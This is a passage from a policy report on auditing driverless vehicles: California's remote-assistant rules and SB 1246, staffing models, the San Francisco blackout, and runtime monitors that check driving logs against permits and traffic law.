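Germany's technical supervision resembles remote assistance. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car continuously. When the car cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, the ADS proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. If the car enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers at once. An auditor can compare the time of each proposal with the time of the supervisor's decision and check what the supervisor could see at the time of the decision.

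### Attention in the driver's seat

A test driver has to watch a car that usually drives well and take over instantly when it doesn't. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people do this kind of work badly. Even a motivated person struggles to stay attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happens. People who rarely take control also lose the skill they need when something difficult happens. A better automated system can make both problems worse because it gives the person less to do.

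In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the test driver had been looking at her phone. The driver's presence in the seat met Uber's requirement for supervision but did not ensure that she was watching the road.

California requires test drivers to have held a licence for three years and to have a nearly clean driving record. Their training must include defensive driving and practice in recovering from hazards, and it must match their experience to the maturity of the system. An auditor can check all of this from files, but not whether a driver was watching the road during a test. Sections 227.32 to 227.36, which govern test drivers, do not require a driver-monitoring camera.

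If a company has such a camera, the authority should ask for the driver's longest glance away from the road as well as the average share of time spent watching it. A driver who watches the road for 95 percent of an hour may have made many short glances at the mirrors, or may have spent three minutes reading a message, in which time a car at 40 miles per hour travels two miles. The longest glance therefore matters more than the average. The auditor can check the car's log to see what was happening during that glance, and can measure how long the driver took to respond to each alert.

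The same test would be unfair to a fallback-ready user. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires this user to be receptive to a takeover request, but not to watch the road throughout. A user who is reading a book may therefore be complying, but not one who is asleep. For Level 3, the useful data are whether the user was awake and in the seat, when the ADS requested a takeover, and when the user took the controls.

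### What California requires of remote staff

Section 227.38 covers remote drivers and section 227.40 covers remote assistants. Both sections apply to test vehicles and to vehicles in commercial service. Remote drivers and assistants must be employees, contractors or designees of the manufacturer and must pass training on the ADS, the tools and the procedure for escalating a problem. The manufacturer may assign each person only the tasks for which it has certified them, and it must keep a current list of the tasks each person may perform.

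The requirements for remote drivers go further. The manufacturer must name each one to the DMV, and each must have held a licence for three years, with no more than one violation point and no drink-driving conviction in the previous ten years. The manufacturer must also explain how it will prevent fatigue. For a remote assistant, section 227.40 requires only a "valid driver's license", does not specify where it must come from, and does not require a fatigue assessment. The lack of a fatigue assessment is strange, because an assistant on a long, quiet shift faces the problem Bainbridge described.

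It is better to start an audit with the vehicles' logs than with training files, which are easy to inspect but also easy to tidy up beforehand. An auditor could choose 50 requests at random from the logs, identify who answered each one, and check whether that person had the right certificate on that date. The auditor could then compare the staffing roster with login records, since a roster shows only who was supposed to be at work.

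The rules also require a continuously monitored communication link. The manufacturer's safety case must give the average and maximum delay between the vehicle and the remote assistant. If 99 percent of messages take 0.1 seconds and the rest take five seconds, the average is about 0.15 seconds, and only the maximum shows the five-second delay. The authority also needs the log, with the time and place of each message, to see how often such delays occur and whether they always occur in the same tunnel.

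### Testing the 30-second and two-minute limits

The 30-second limit on answering emergency calls also applies to the voice device in the vehicle. For telephone calls, dispatch centres usually have their own records of the delay. The delay should be measured until a person with knowledge of the vehicle answers, because a recorded greeting does not meet the rule.

Unannounced test calls would help, but a few are not enough. If a company answers 95 percent of calls on time, it will answer all of ten test calls on time about 60 percent of the time. The authority would need 59 calls to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one late answer. It should also make some of them on busy nights, because a company that answers promptly at ten on a Sunday morning may still be slow during a major fire.

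State law, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires the person who answers to have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads". No one can follow thousands of cars at once, so this presumably means being able to find any vehicle quickly and understand its situation. A test caller could check this by asking which lane a car is blocking, whether it has passengers and whether it can move.

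The two-minute limit for geofencing messages covers only the manufacturer's instruction to its fleet. The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), is stricter than the rule's wording and states that vehicles inside the area must exit and no others may enter. Location data would show whether vehicles complied.

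Cities have to prepare for this before an emergency. Manufacturers have 30 business days to supply the necessary information after an official says they want to use geofencing, so a fire chief who first asks during a fire may be too late. Drills also raise a legal problem, since the rules define a geofencing message as one sent because of an emergency, which a drill is not. The DMV would do well to get manufacturers' written agreement to drills.

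The reports that manufacturers already file will leave out many failures of remote supervision. California counts a stopped car as a "vehicle immobilization" only if someone must retrieve it or a human must drive it away, at the scene or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes while it waits for a remote assistant, and then drives off by itself, does not count. The authority needs the log of requests for assistance to find such cases.

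### How many vehicles can one assistant support?

California's regulations set no ratio of vehicles to assistants, but they require the manufacturer to describe how it decides how many assistants to have available. Waymo had about 70 on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026). That is one for every 43 vehicles in the fleet, but the committee did not know how many were operating at once.

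Whether 43 vehicles per assistant is too many depends on how often the vehicles need help and how long each request takes. Suppose that all 3,000 vehicles are on the road, each asks for help once an hour, and an assistant needs one minute to handle each request. (The request rate and handling time are invented.) The requests then create 3,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 50 assistants busy. With 70 on duty, 20 are free on average.

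Requests arrive unevenly, so some may still have to wait. Telephone engineers use A. K. Erlang's formula to estimate the share of requests that wait longer than a time *t*, which is *P* × e^(−(*c* − *a*)*t*/*h*). Here *P* is the chance that every assistant is busy, *c* is the number of assistants, *a* is the number that the work would keep busy, and *h* is the average handling time. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and that handling times vary randomly around their average. The table counts a request as late if it waits more than 30 seconds. This threshold is used only for convenience, because California's 30-second limit covers calls from emergency officials, not requests from vehicles.

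| Vehicles | Assistants | Minutes per request | Requests answered late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 70 | 1.0 | Fewer than one in a million |
| 86 | 2 | 1.0 | About 45% |
| 3,000 | 70 | 1.3 | About 6% |
| 3,000 | 70 | 1.5 | The queue grows for as long as demand stays this high |

The first two companies have the same ratio, but the small one performs far worse because two simultaneous requests occupy its entire staff. This could also happen inside a large company if only certain assistants may handle certain types of request, as California's certification rule implies, because the company would then have several small teams instead of one team of 70.

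The last two rows show that a small increase in the time per request can eliminate a comfortable margin. An extra 18 seconds makes about 6 percent of answers late, and an extra 30 seconds overwhelms the staff. A regulator that knows only the ratio can't tell these situations apart, so it needs the distribution of waiting times for each type of request and each hour of the day.

### The San Francisco blackout

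On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation reported that Waymo's vehicles stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive and demanded that the company take its cars off the streets.

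Waymo explained afterwards that its cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff at dark traffic lights, and that these requests had created a backlog. Erlang's formula can't describe such an event because the requests were not independent. One power cut caused many cars to request confirmation at about the same time.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 1,593 stops had produced a request at the same instant, and that each of 70 assistants took exactly one minute per request. About 96 percent of the requests would have waited at least a minute, and the last would have waited 22 minutes. Yet the surge would barely have shown in a daily average, because the fleet in the earlier example makes 72,000 requests a day and the blackout would have added only about 2 percent. The real stops were spread over a longer period, so these figures are not an estimate of what happened that night.

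A ratio of one assistant to five vehicles would have required 600 assistants. In the extreme case, 62 percent of requests would still have waited at least a minute, though none more than two minutes. That is a great improvement, but it would have taken more than eight times the staff, most of whom would have had little to do on an ordinary day.

Two other remedies look cheaper. A few people assigned only to the emergency line could probably have answered the 31 calls from dispatchers promptly. Waymo can also reduce the number of requests. The California State Assembly reported that the company had since updated its vehicles to understand traffic signals better in a blackout. If the update works, it will help more than a large increase in staff, but a fixed ratio would require the same number of staff with or without it.

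California did not yet have its 30-second limit when the blackout happened. The same 53-minute wait would now clearly breach it. To prevent another such wait, the DMV could ask each company how many requests it can handle at once, then set a scenario, such as 100 junctions with their traffic lights out at rush hour, and have the company demonstrate the result in a simulation.

Some problems need a person on the street. Engadget reported that on July 4, 2026, Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of power in heavy traffic and had to wait for tow trucks. A remote assistant can't move a car with a flat battery, so how quickly a technician arrives also matters.

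### The dispute over ratios and overseas staff

At a US Senate hearing on February 4, 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, acknowledged that some of the company's remote assistants worked in the Philippines. Others worked in Arizona and Michigan. Senator Ed Markey objected that using assistants in the Philippines created safety and security risks. Peña replied that the assistants gave guidance and did not drive the cars.

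California state senator Dave Cortese promoted a bill, SB 1246, that would have limited where remote staff could work and how many vehicles each could cover. An early version required at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1246* (2026) amendments of May 14 changed this to one for every five. The bill would also have required remote assistants and drivers to work in the United States and hold California licences.

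The strongest evidence for a ratio of one person to five vehicles came from a study by Bogg and Birrell, which the California Assembly Committee on Transportation summarised. They found that people supervised best when responsible for five to seven vehicles, and could briefly handle up to nine before their performance fell significantly. With only three, people tended to interfere too much because they mistook normal driving for a fault. On this evidence, the bill's original ratio of one to three might have made supervision worse.

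But Bogg and Birrell studied people who continuously watched vehicles without driving or intervening, whereas Waymo's assistants respond to requests for help from cars. A person who cannot watch 43 cars at once may easily handle occasional requests from them. The study would be more relevant if a company relied on remote staff to notice dangers that its ADS had missed. An authority therefore needs to know what the assistants do before it can choose a sensible ratio of cars to assistants.

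The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association argued that legislators should first see how the new 30-second rule worked. Tesla and Zoox also opposed the bill. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that the bill treated remote drivers and assistants alike although their work was very different. The bill's sponsor, the Service Employees International Union, cited the blackout in reply to the industry. It also wanted the new jobs to stay in the United States, because driverless vehicles were replacing American workers.

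In June, the Assembly's transportation committee recommended removing the ratio, reasoning that the technology would improve and soon make a number based on today's vehicles out of date. It also doubted that California could lawfully require a California licence, which would exclude Americans who live in other states. By July 1, the bill no longer included the ratio. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the amended bill on September 30, 2026, but its requirements do not take effect until July 1, 2028.

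The final law requires remote drivers to work in the United States and hold a licence valid for driving in California, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). The summary lists no such requirement for remote assistants, so companies can apparently keep using assistants abroad. However, the law's findings declare that people who provide "remote input" must also be in the country, to avoid longer delays.

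Delay alone is a weak reason to keep assistants in the country. Light takes roughly 0.06 seconds to travel through optical fibre from San Francisco to Manila, and a car at 20 miles per hour moves about half a metre in that time. Real networks are slower, but assistants can usually work with a delay because the ADS continues to brake and steer. A remote driver can tolerate much less delay. The difficulty of inspection is a better reason for concern about overseas staff, since a California official can't easily visit an office in the Philippines to check the roster against the people at the desks.

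The law requires enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions the manufacturer has identified in its planning, rather than a set ratio. Staff must be able to respond "immediately" to every call or incident. This suits a blackout better than a ratio would, because it covers peak rather than average demand. But the manufacturer estimates the peak, and the text quoted by GovBuddy makes an exception when a wider telecommunications failure disrupts a vehicle's connection. A long power cut could disable mobile phone masts, so companies may invoke the exception in the kind of emergency that led to the law.

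The law also covers cars that nobody can move remotely. Manufacturers must send local technicians immediately after certain incidents or when an emergency official asks, and must tell local authorities where their vehicles are during a fleetwide failure. They must also acknowledge a geofencing message within two minutes, which will give officials their own record of the response. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), a city can sue for up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes.

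From 2028, manufacturers must send the DMV quarterly data on technicians' response times and on their handling of immobilised vehicles, obstructions, crashes and emergency requests. The official summary does not mention how long vehicles wait for a remote assistant, but the DMV can ask for that figure when a company applies for a permit. It would reveal more about staffing than the number of vehicles per assistant would.

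## How can a driving record be checked against permit limits and traffic law?

Driving logs consist mostly of numbers, often recorded several times a second. Nobody could read the logs of a whole fleet, so a computer has to compare them with the permit and traffic law. First, somebody must turn each written condition into a test with a definite answer. Engineers call the software that runs such a test a runtime monitor. It can run in the moving vehicle or later, on recorded data.

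### From permit to test

The conditions of the operational design domain (ODD), such as road types, speeds and weather, are the easiest to turn into tests. But permits may word them differently, and if one excludes "heavy rain" and another excludes "inclement weather", the same test won't work for both. BSI PAS 1883, a British specification from 2020, and ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, provide a common vocabulary. Both sort the conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own speed). They list what a manufacturer should describe but let the manufacturer set the limits.

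Engineers often write an operational design domain (ODD) in YAML, a plain-text format that both people and programs can read. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that compares such a description with the conditions around the vehicle at one moment. The tool translates both into logical constraints and passes them to the Z3 solver, which returns SAT (satisfiable) if some set of values satisfies every constraint at once and UNSAT if none does.

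Their example is a parking assistant. It works on a curve if the parking area is longer than 12 metres, but not if the surface has a puddle or snow and the location is on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. As a formula, its ODD is:

(length > 12 AND curve) AND NOT ((puddle OR snow) AND (on shoulder OR partly in lane))

Suppose the car reaches a 13-metre area on a curve, on a snowy shoulder. The parts of the formula before and after NOT are both true, which makes the whole formula false. Z3 therefore returns UNSAT, meaning the car is outside its operational design domain (ODD). If an auditor tests only the part of the permit before NOT, Z3 returns SAT, which wrongly indicates that the car is inside its ODD.

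The tool can also test an ODD without any driving data. For example, if a draft permit required a speed both above 40 and below 30 miles per hour, Z3 would return UNSAT, and the official would know before approval that no vehicle could comply.

Missing data can make a car appear to be inside its ODD. If the log in the parking example has no surface reading, Z3 can use any surface that makes the formula true, such as dry asphalt, and it returns SAT. The auditor should therefore also use Z3 to check whether any possible surface would put the car outside its ODD. If one would, the record does not prove compliance.

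Rafie and colleagues ran 145 tests, each comparing the tool's translation with the expected one. They also checked up to 5,000 situations against a small ODD with six variables and a large one with 1,000, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. But one car taking one reading a second would produce 5,000 situations in only 83 minutes of driving, and a fleet of 3,000 cars would do so in less than two seconds. When all the readings are present, an ordinary program can compare them with the limits with less computation. The solver is more useful for finding contradictions in a permit and handling gaps in a log.

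No tool can check a driving record against a limit that the manufacturer left out. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that ODDs written by experts are often incomplete, especially about how conditions interact. For example, a car might handle low speeds in the rain and high speeds on a dry road, but not high speeds in the rain. A permit with separate limits for rain and speed would still allow the car to drive fast in the rain.

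Christensen and colleagues instead build the ODD from conditions that someone has already recorded and labelled as acceptable. Their method gives a new situation a closeness score between 0 and 1 for each recorded condition, then combines the scores *a*₁, *a*₂, … as 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…. Scores of 0.5 and 0.4 would give 0.7. The situation is inside the ODD if the result reaches a set threshold. They tested the method on artificial data and an aviation case, but not on road vehicles. An ODD defined this way would make a poor permit, because neither a police officer nor a passenger could tell where the boundary lies, and new data could move it. The method could still help an authority find dangerous combinations of conditions that a written permit overlooks.

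### A traffic rule, symbol by symbol

A traffic rule usually depends on what happened before or what must happen next, so checking a single moment of a driving record is not enough. Temporal logic adds terms such as "always", "once" and "until" to ordinary logic. According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a survey by Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), researchers have used temporal logic to encode parts of German traffic law and of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty. They began with motorway rules on following distance and overtaking, and later added right of way and traffic lights at urban junctions.

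Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, give a formula for following another vehicle at a safe distance. With its terms shortened, it is:

G((same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O₀₋₁₀(cut-in ∧ O₁ ¬cut-in)) ⇒ safe distance)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | At every moment in the record |
| ∧ | And |
| ¬ | Not |
| O₀₋₁₀ | At least once between ten time steps ago and now |
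| O₁ | Exactly one time step ago |
| ⇒ | If the left side is true, the right side must be true |

The expression "cut-in ∧ O₁ ¬cut-in" is true when another car is cutting in but was not doing so one time step earlier, which marks the start of the cut-in. A time step is 0.2 seconds, so O₀₋₁₀ covers the last two seconds. The rule requires the car to keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle started to cut in during the last two seconds. Without this exception, a car would break the rule whenever another driver squeezed in front of it.

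The formula needs a value for "safe distance", and a common choice is the distance the car covers in two seconds. The table applies the formula with this value to six moments from an invented trip, with the automated driving system (ADS) engaged throughout. The invented permit allows driving only on city streets, at speeds up to 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour) and in rain up to 4 millimetres an hour. A van cuts in front of the car at 14:06:40.

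| Row | Time | Road | Speed (m/s) | Rain (mm/h) | Distance ahead (m) | Distance required (m) | Within ODD? | Following rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14:02:10 | City street | 12 | 1 | 30 | 24 | Yes | Kept |
| B | 14:06:40 | City street | 12 | 1 | 15 | 24 | Yes | Kept, because of the cut-in |
| C | 14:06:43 | City street | 10 | 1 | 16 | 20 | Yes | Broken |
| D | 14:15:20 | City street | 10 | 6 | 35 | 20 | No, too much rain | Kept |
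| E | 14:21:05 | Freeway | 14 | 2 | 20 | 28 | No, wrong road | Broken |
| F | 14:30:00 | City street | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Yes | Kept |

At 14:06:43 the van had been in front for three seconds, so the exception no longer applied and the car was four metres too close. On the freeway the car was eight metres too close, and its permit excludes that road. The rain at 14:15:20 put the car outside its ODD, but that might not be a breach if the car was already heading to a safe place to stop. To decide, the auditor needs another column showing when the ADS began its fallback.

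Signal temporal logic, the version of temporal logic that Halder and colleagues use, can also measure how badly a car broke a rule. The standard measure takes the worst moment, which for this trip is eight metres too close. This is useful for sorting cases, but the result is the same whether the car was too close for one second or ten minutes. Halder and colleagues found a similar weakness when they compared 21 possible paths around a broken-down vehicle. At one point in the manoeuvre, the standard measure gave 11 of the paths the same score, although some returned to the lane much sooner than others. They therefore devised a measure that counts both distance and time. An authority would also want to count both when setting penalties.

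### Whose number?

Whether a following distance counts as a violation can depend on the threshold chosen. Suppose that at 14:06:43 the van was also travelling at 10 metres per second. The car's 16-metre gap broke the two-second rule, which required 20 metres, but it would have satisfied a rule based on stopping distance. If the van braked hard and the car braked equally hard one second later, the car would need only the 10 metres it covers in that second.

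A third test uses time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. Here the gap was not closing, so the car would pass even if it were one metre behind the van. *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure and requires at least two seconds to a collision. In its example, a car travelling at 5 metres per second is about to enter one of two lanes. In the right lane, a car 5.5 metres ahead is moving at 2 metres per second, so the collision would come in about 1.8 seconds and entering that lane would break the rule. The rule allows the car to enter the left lane, where another car is equally close but also moving at 5 metres per second.

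Labzhaniia and colleagues' monitor forecasts the movement of other vehicles by assuming that each keeps its current acceleration, so its verdict is valid only if that forecast is correct. An auditor with a complete log can see what the other vehicles did next, which helps in judging the forecast. But it would be unfair to judge the car's driving by information that was not available at the time.

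California law doesn't specify which of these tests to use. Section 21703 of its Vehicle Code forbids a driver to follow another vehicle more closely than is "reasonable and prudent", considering speed, traffic and the condition of the road. *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) identifies unclear thresholds like this as a major obstacle to detecting illegal driving by automated vehicles. The authority could publish a numerical threshold and use it only for screening, with a human reviewing every case below it. Following more closely for a good reason would then not automatically count as a violation.

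Duties also change from place to place. When a school bus stops with its red lights flashing on a divided road, drivers coming the other way must stop in New York but not in California. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes using large language models to derive machine-checkable requirements from the law that applies to a given scenario. This could save much of the slow work of encoding a whole traffic code by hand. But a mistake in one formula would cause every vehicle in the state to be misjudged, so a lawyer should approve each formula before anyone relies on it. Manas and colleagues describe a method by McLachlan and colleagues that translates the law into structured English and then into logic, and draws the result as diagrams called Lawmaps. Lawyers could check the English and the diagrams without learning temporal logic.

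### Monitors with a proof

A monitor is software and may contain errors. Tests can find some of them, but only in the cases tested. Researchers can go further with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Manas and colleagues report that Rizaldi and colleagues formalised several traffic rules in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and mechanically verified rules such as the one on safe distance. Labzhaniia and colleagues report that Rizaldi's group also built a formally verified monitor.

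A proof of this kind can establish that the monitor's verdict agrees with the formula for every possible log. In a dispute, the manufacturer then can't blame a programming error in the part that the proof covers. The proof does not show that the formula agrees with the law. For example, Halder and colleagues' formula for an approaching ambulance requires the car to shift to the left, but in their simulation the car moves to the right to let it pass. This may be only a mislabelled term. A driving instructor who read the rule in plain English would probably notice the discrepancy, but a proof that the monitor applies the formula correctly would not reveal it.

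The difficulty in checking a driving record lies in the data rather than in running the checks. Each rule check takes Labzhaniia and colleagues' program well under a millisecond, even with many vehicles nearby.

### When the vehicle's own perception fails

Suppose the permit excludes construction zones, and the car was driving through one at 14:02:10. Its cameras recorded the cones, but its software failed to recognise them, so the log shows an ordinary city street. Because the log is wrong, the monitor finds no breach, even if the formula is correct and the monitor's proof is sound.

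This failure is especially troublesome because the error that causes the breach also removes the evidence of it. The construction-zone example is realistic, since Waymo's cars have driven into such zones. The rule on following distance has the same weakness. If the car doesn't detect a cyclist 10 metres ahead, the log may instead give the distance to a van 30 metres ahead, and the car will appear to have kept a safe distance when it was dangerously close to the cyclist. Manas and colleagues note that small alterations to a stop sign can cause the software to classify it as a speed limit sign. The log would then not show that the car had passed a stop sign.

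One remedy is to keep the raw images as well as the software's interpretation of them, and have a person or a different program check a sample. The data recorder that California requires is of limited help because it only has to preserve the 30 seconds before a collision. An authority that wants to examine uneventful driving must ask the manufacturer to keep more data, and a fleet's video takes up a lot of storage.

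Software can also suggest objects that a car may have failed to detect. Manas and colleagues describe a method that infers them from the rest of the scene, much as a driver who sees a ball roll into the road expects a child. On two sets of real driving data, its first suggestion was correct 87 percent of the time. The suggestions could help an auditor decide which videos to watch first, but they could not prove that a car missed something, because they are based on what such scenes usually contain.

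Evidence from outside the vehicle is stronger because it doesn't rely on the car's own record. City records show where street works were permitted, a signal controller can record when a light was red, and a weather station measures rain. Kröger and Brettin raise the question of continuous external monitoring because, in some failures they worked through, a vehicle would have kept driving in conditions that its design or traffic rules did not allow. They did not test such a system, so its cost and accuracy remain open questions.

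The authority would need no new equipment to check whether cars recognise construction zones. It could compare the cars' recorded positions with the city's list of lane closures to find every time a car passed through a closure while it was in force. If there were 200 such passes and the cars logged a construction zone in 188 of them, an auditor could watch the video of the other 12. Some of these would not be failures, because crews finish early and lists contain mistakes, but the auditor would find any real failures among them without relying on the cars to recognise cones. The method would still miss street works that nobody had reported.

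The California DMV requires a manufacturer to certify that it has a process for keeping its maps up to date which considers reliable public information where appropriate. If a car enters a closure that the city published the day before, the investigator should therefore ask about the map as well as the cameras. A car from the same fleet that passed an hour earlier might provide further evidence. But two cars with the same software may overlook the same cones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent witnesses.

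### Rules that conflict

Sometimes a car can't obey every rule at once. If a broken-down vehicle blocks its lane, the car must either cross the line or wait. California's safety exception may allow the crossing, so a monitor needs to check whether the exception applies as well as report that the car crossed the line.

One proposal is to rank the rules in advance, in a "rulebook", so that a car may break a less important rule to obey a more important one. Minimum-violation planning uses this ranking to search for the path that violates the rules least, giving priority to the more important ones. Halder and colleagues grade each path on each rule, with 0 meaning full compliance, and combine the grades into one score. They multiply the grade for the most important rule by a number so large that breaches of less important rules, even combined, cannot outweigh a breach of it.

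For the broken-down vehicle they rank avoiding a collision first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. The score is 32 × collision + 4 × lack of progress + time or distance out of lane. These are the grades behind their five scores:

| Path | Collision | Lack of progress | Out of lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
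| Passes farther ahead but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The car should pass the broken-down vehicle and return to its lane. If staying in the lane ranked above making progress, though, the car might wait behind the vehicle until someone towed it. The order of the rules is therefore a policy decision, and an authority should see it before approving the car. In Halder and colleagues' longer list of 12 rules, staying in the lane ranks above giving way at a junction, which many officials would object to.

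An older method applies the rules one at a time, in order of importance. It finds the best result for the first rule, discards every path that does worse, and moves on to the next. Halder and colleagues compared this method with the new one on 1,750 traffic scenarios from a public benchmark. The older method found no usable path in 51.3 percent of them. In the rest, the two methods produced paths of nearly equal quality, but the older one took 4.9 seconds on average and the new one 0.38 seconds. A car moving at 12 metres per second travels 59 metres in 4.9 seconds and less than five metres in 0.38. The tests were simulations in which the planner assumed that everyone else would keep a constant velocity. Halder and colleagues have not yet tested the planner on a real road.

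Ma and Yu (2023), in *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving*, report that their own law-aware system raised a vehicle's overall compliance rate from 13.85 to 84.46 percent. These percentages depend on the rules and thresholds they chose to encode, so an authority can't use them to determine what share of trips in California would be lawful.

A planner might be even more useful for investigating a violation than for driving a car. Suppose a robotaxi crossed a solid line and its maker claims that it had to avoid a cyclist. The investigator could give the planner the recorded scene and ask for a path that protected the cyclist without crossing the line. If the planner finds one that the car could have followed, the maker's claim looks weak. If it finds none, that supports the claim but doesn't prove it, because the planner tries a limited number of paths and may miss the best one.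 The investigator should also use only what the car could have detected at the time, so that the car isn't faulted for failing to predict later events.

### Stopping and starting again

The ADS needs a live monitor for its ODD because it has to react before a breach becomes serious. An exit from the ODD, a serious fault or an alert from a remote assistant can each trigger a fallback to a minimal risk condition.

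The ODD trigger is hard to set when readings fluctuate around the limit. If the limit is 4 millimetres of rain an hour and the readings alternate between 3.9 and 4.1, a car that responded to each reading would repeatedly stop and start. If it waited for several minutes of steady rain before stopping, it would drive outside its ODD for that time. A sensible compromise is to stop above 4 and start again only below 3. The manufacturer should declare both thresholds and any delay so that an auditor can check the log against them.

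Kröger and Brettin examined what should happen after a private self-driving car stops in a minimal risk condition. European Union rules let a fully automated vehicle leave that condition only after self-checks by the automated driving system (ADS), a human operator or both confirm that the cause has gone. The international standard ISO 23793-1 always requires a human to be involved. In Germany, a technical supervisor decides on the ADS's proposals and must suggest another manoeuvre if the vehicle requests one. Under Swiss rules, if the ADS can't move the car by itself, only a driver at the scene may do so. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules for a car whose fault persists, although somebody has to remove it from the road.

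An auditor can test the European condition with a log of why the car stopped, the remote operator's confirmation and the restart. If the car stopped because of heavy rain and restarted while it was raining just as hard, the confirmation was probably wrong. But the evidence again comes mainly from the car, so if a faulty sensor caused the stop, the remote operator may have to rely on the same sensor to decide whether to continue.

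Moving a stopped car can be more dangerous than leaving it there. On a motorway, the remote connection might fail halfway through the manoeuvre, a damaged car might swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who have adjusted to a stationary car might not expect it to move. But a car stopped in a live traffic lane is also dangerous, so the operator may have no acceptable option. Kröger and Brettin reached these conclusions by working through five causes of a stop in two brainstorming sessions, with no more than eight participants. Their work provides good evidence of what can go wrong but little evidence of how often it does.

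Stopping can also break the law. Section 22400 of California's Vehicle Code forbids a complete stop that blocks the normal and reasonable movement of traffic, unless the stop is necessary for safe operation or to comply with the law. A stop after a brake failure clearly falls within the safety exception. A stop because the software mistook a plastic bag for a boulder is harder to defend, though there may have been no safer option after that error.

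A monitor can easily miss such a case, as the invented log shows. At 14:30:00 the car was stationary on a permitted street in light rain, so it complied with both the permit and the rule on following distance. Even if it had stood in front of a fire station for an hour, the table would have shown no breach. A car that stops in every uncertain situation will comply with most rules about speed and distance. The monitor therefore also needs a rule about obstruction, for example that a car stopped in a traffic lane with nothing ahead of it must move within two minutes. A breach of that rule would prompt an investigation into why the car stopped and whether it could have reached the kerb.

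Kröger and Brettin suggest that a manufacturer could avoid some of these cases by narrowing the ODD, so that a car drives only where it can also stop at an acceptable risk. A car might be able to drive through a long tunnel without difficulty but have nowhere to stop in it. Excluding the tunnel would make the service less useful and some trips longer, but an authority could then check the limit from a map and the car's position, without deciding afterwards whether a stop in the tunnel was the least bad choice.

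## How much can testing before approval prove?

Before approving a driverless service, an authority has to judge how the cars will behave on future journeys. A runtime monitor can check only journeys that a car has already made, so the authority relies on tests. Manufacturers test on closed tracks, in simulators, and on public roads with a driver ready to take over.

| Test | What it shows well | What it can miss |
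|---|---|---|
| Track | How the real car, with its real sensors and brakes, handles a staged event | Anything the engineers did not think to stage |
| Simulation | How the software handles thousands of variations, including very dangerous ones | Anything the simulator gets wrong about sensors, roads or people |
| Supervised road miles | How the car copes with real traffic that nobody arranged | Rare events, and how a dangerous moment would have ended without the driver |

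Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its car can handle construction zones. On a track, its engineers can set out cones and send the car through 50 times, at different speeds and in different light. Because they know where every cone stood, they can find the car's mistakes without relying on its own perception. But they chose the layout, and the test leaves out things the car could meet on a real road, such as dirty cones or a worker waving traffic past a stop sign.

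A simulator can run thousands of layouts overnight. Many simulations start from a recorded drive, and in the simplest ones the other cars repeat what they did in the recording. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, the car behind it won't react, and the simulator may show a crash that wouldn't have happened on the road.

On public roads, the car encounters road layouts that nobody designed to test it, but not often. If a test driver sees the car heading for road workers, the driver will take over. The manufacturer then has to estimate what would have happened if the driver hadn't, usually in a simulator, so its road evidence depends partly on its simulation evidence.

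California used to collect reports of all such takeovers. The California State Assembly explains that under the April 2026 rules, manufacturers that are testing report hard braking and takeovers caused by a system failure. Braking counts as hard if the car loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) of speed and slows at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

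Hard braking is much more common than crashing, so a short test can measure how often it happens. Hard braking also matters for safety, since rear-end collisions made up 58 percent of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. But the speed threshold excludes most residential streets, and counting hard braking would miss a car that didn't brake because it failed to detect a pedestrian.

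### From a scenario to a pass mark

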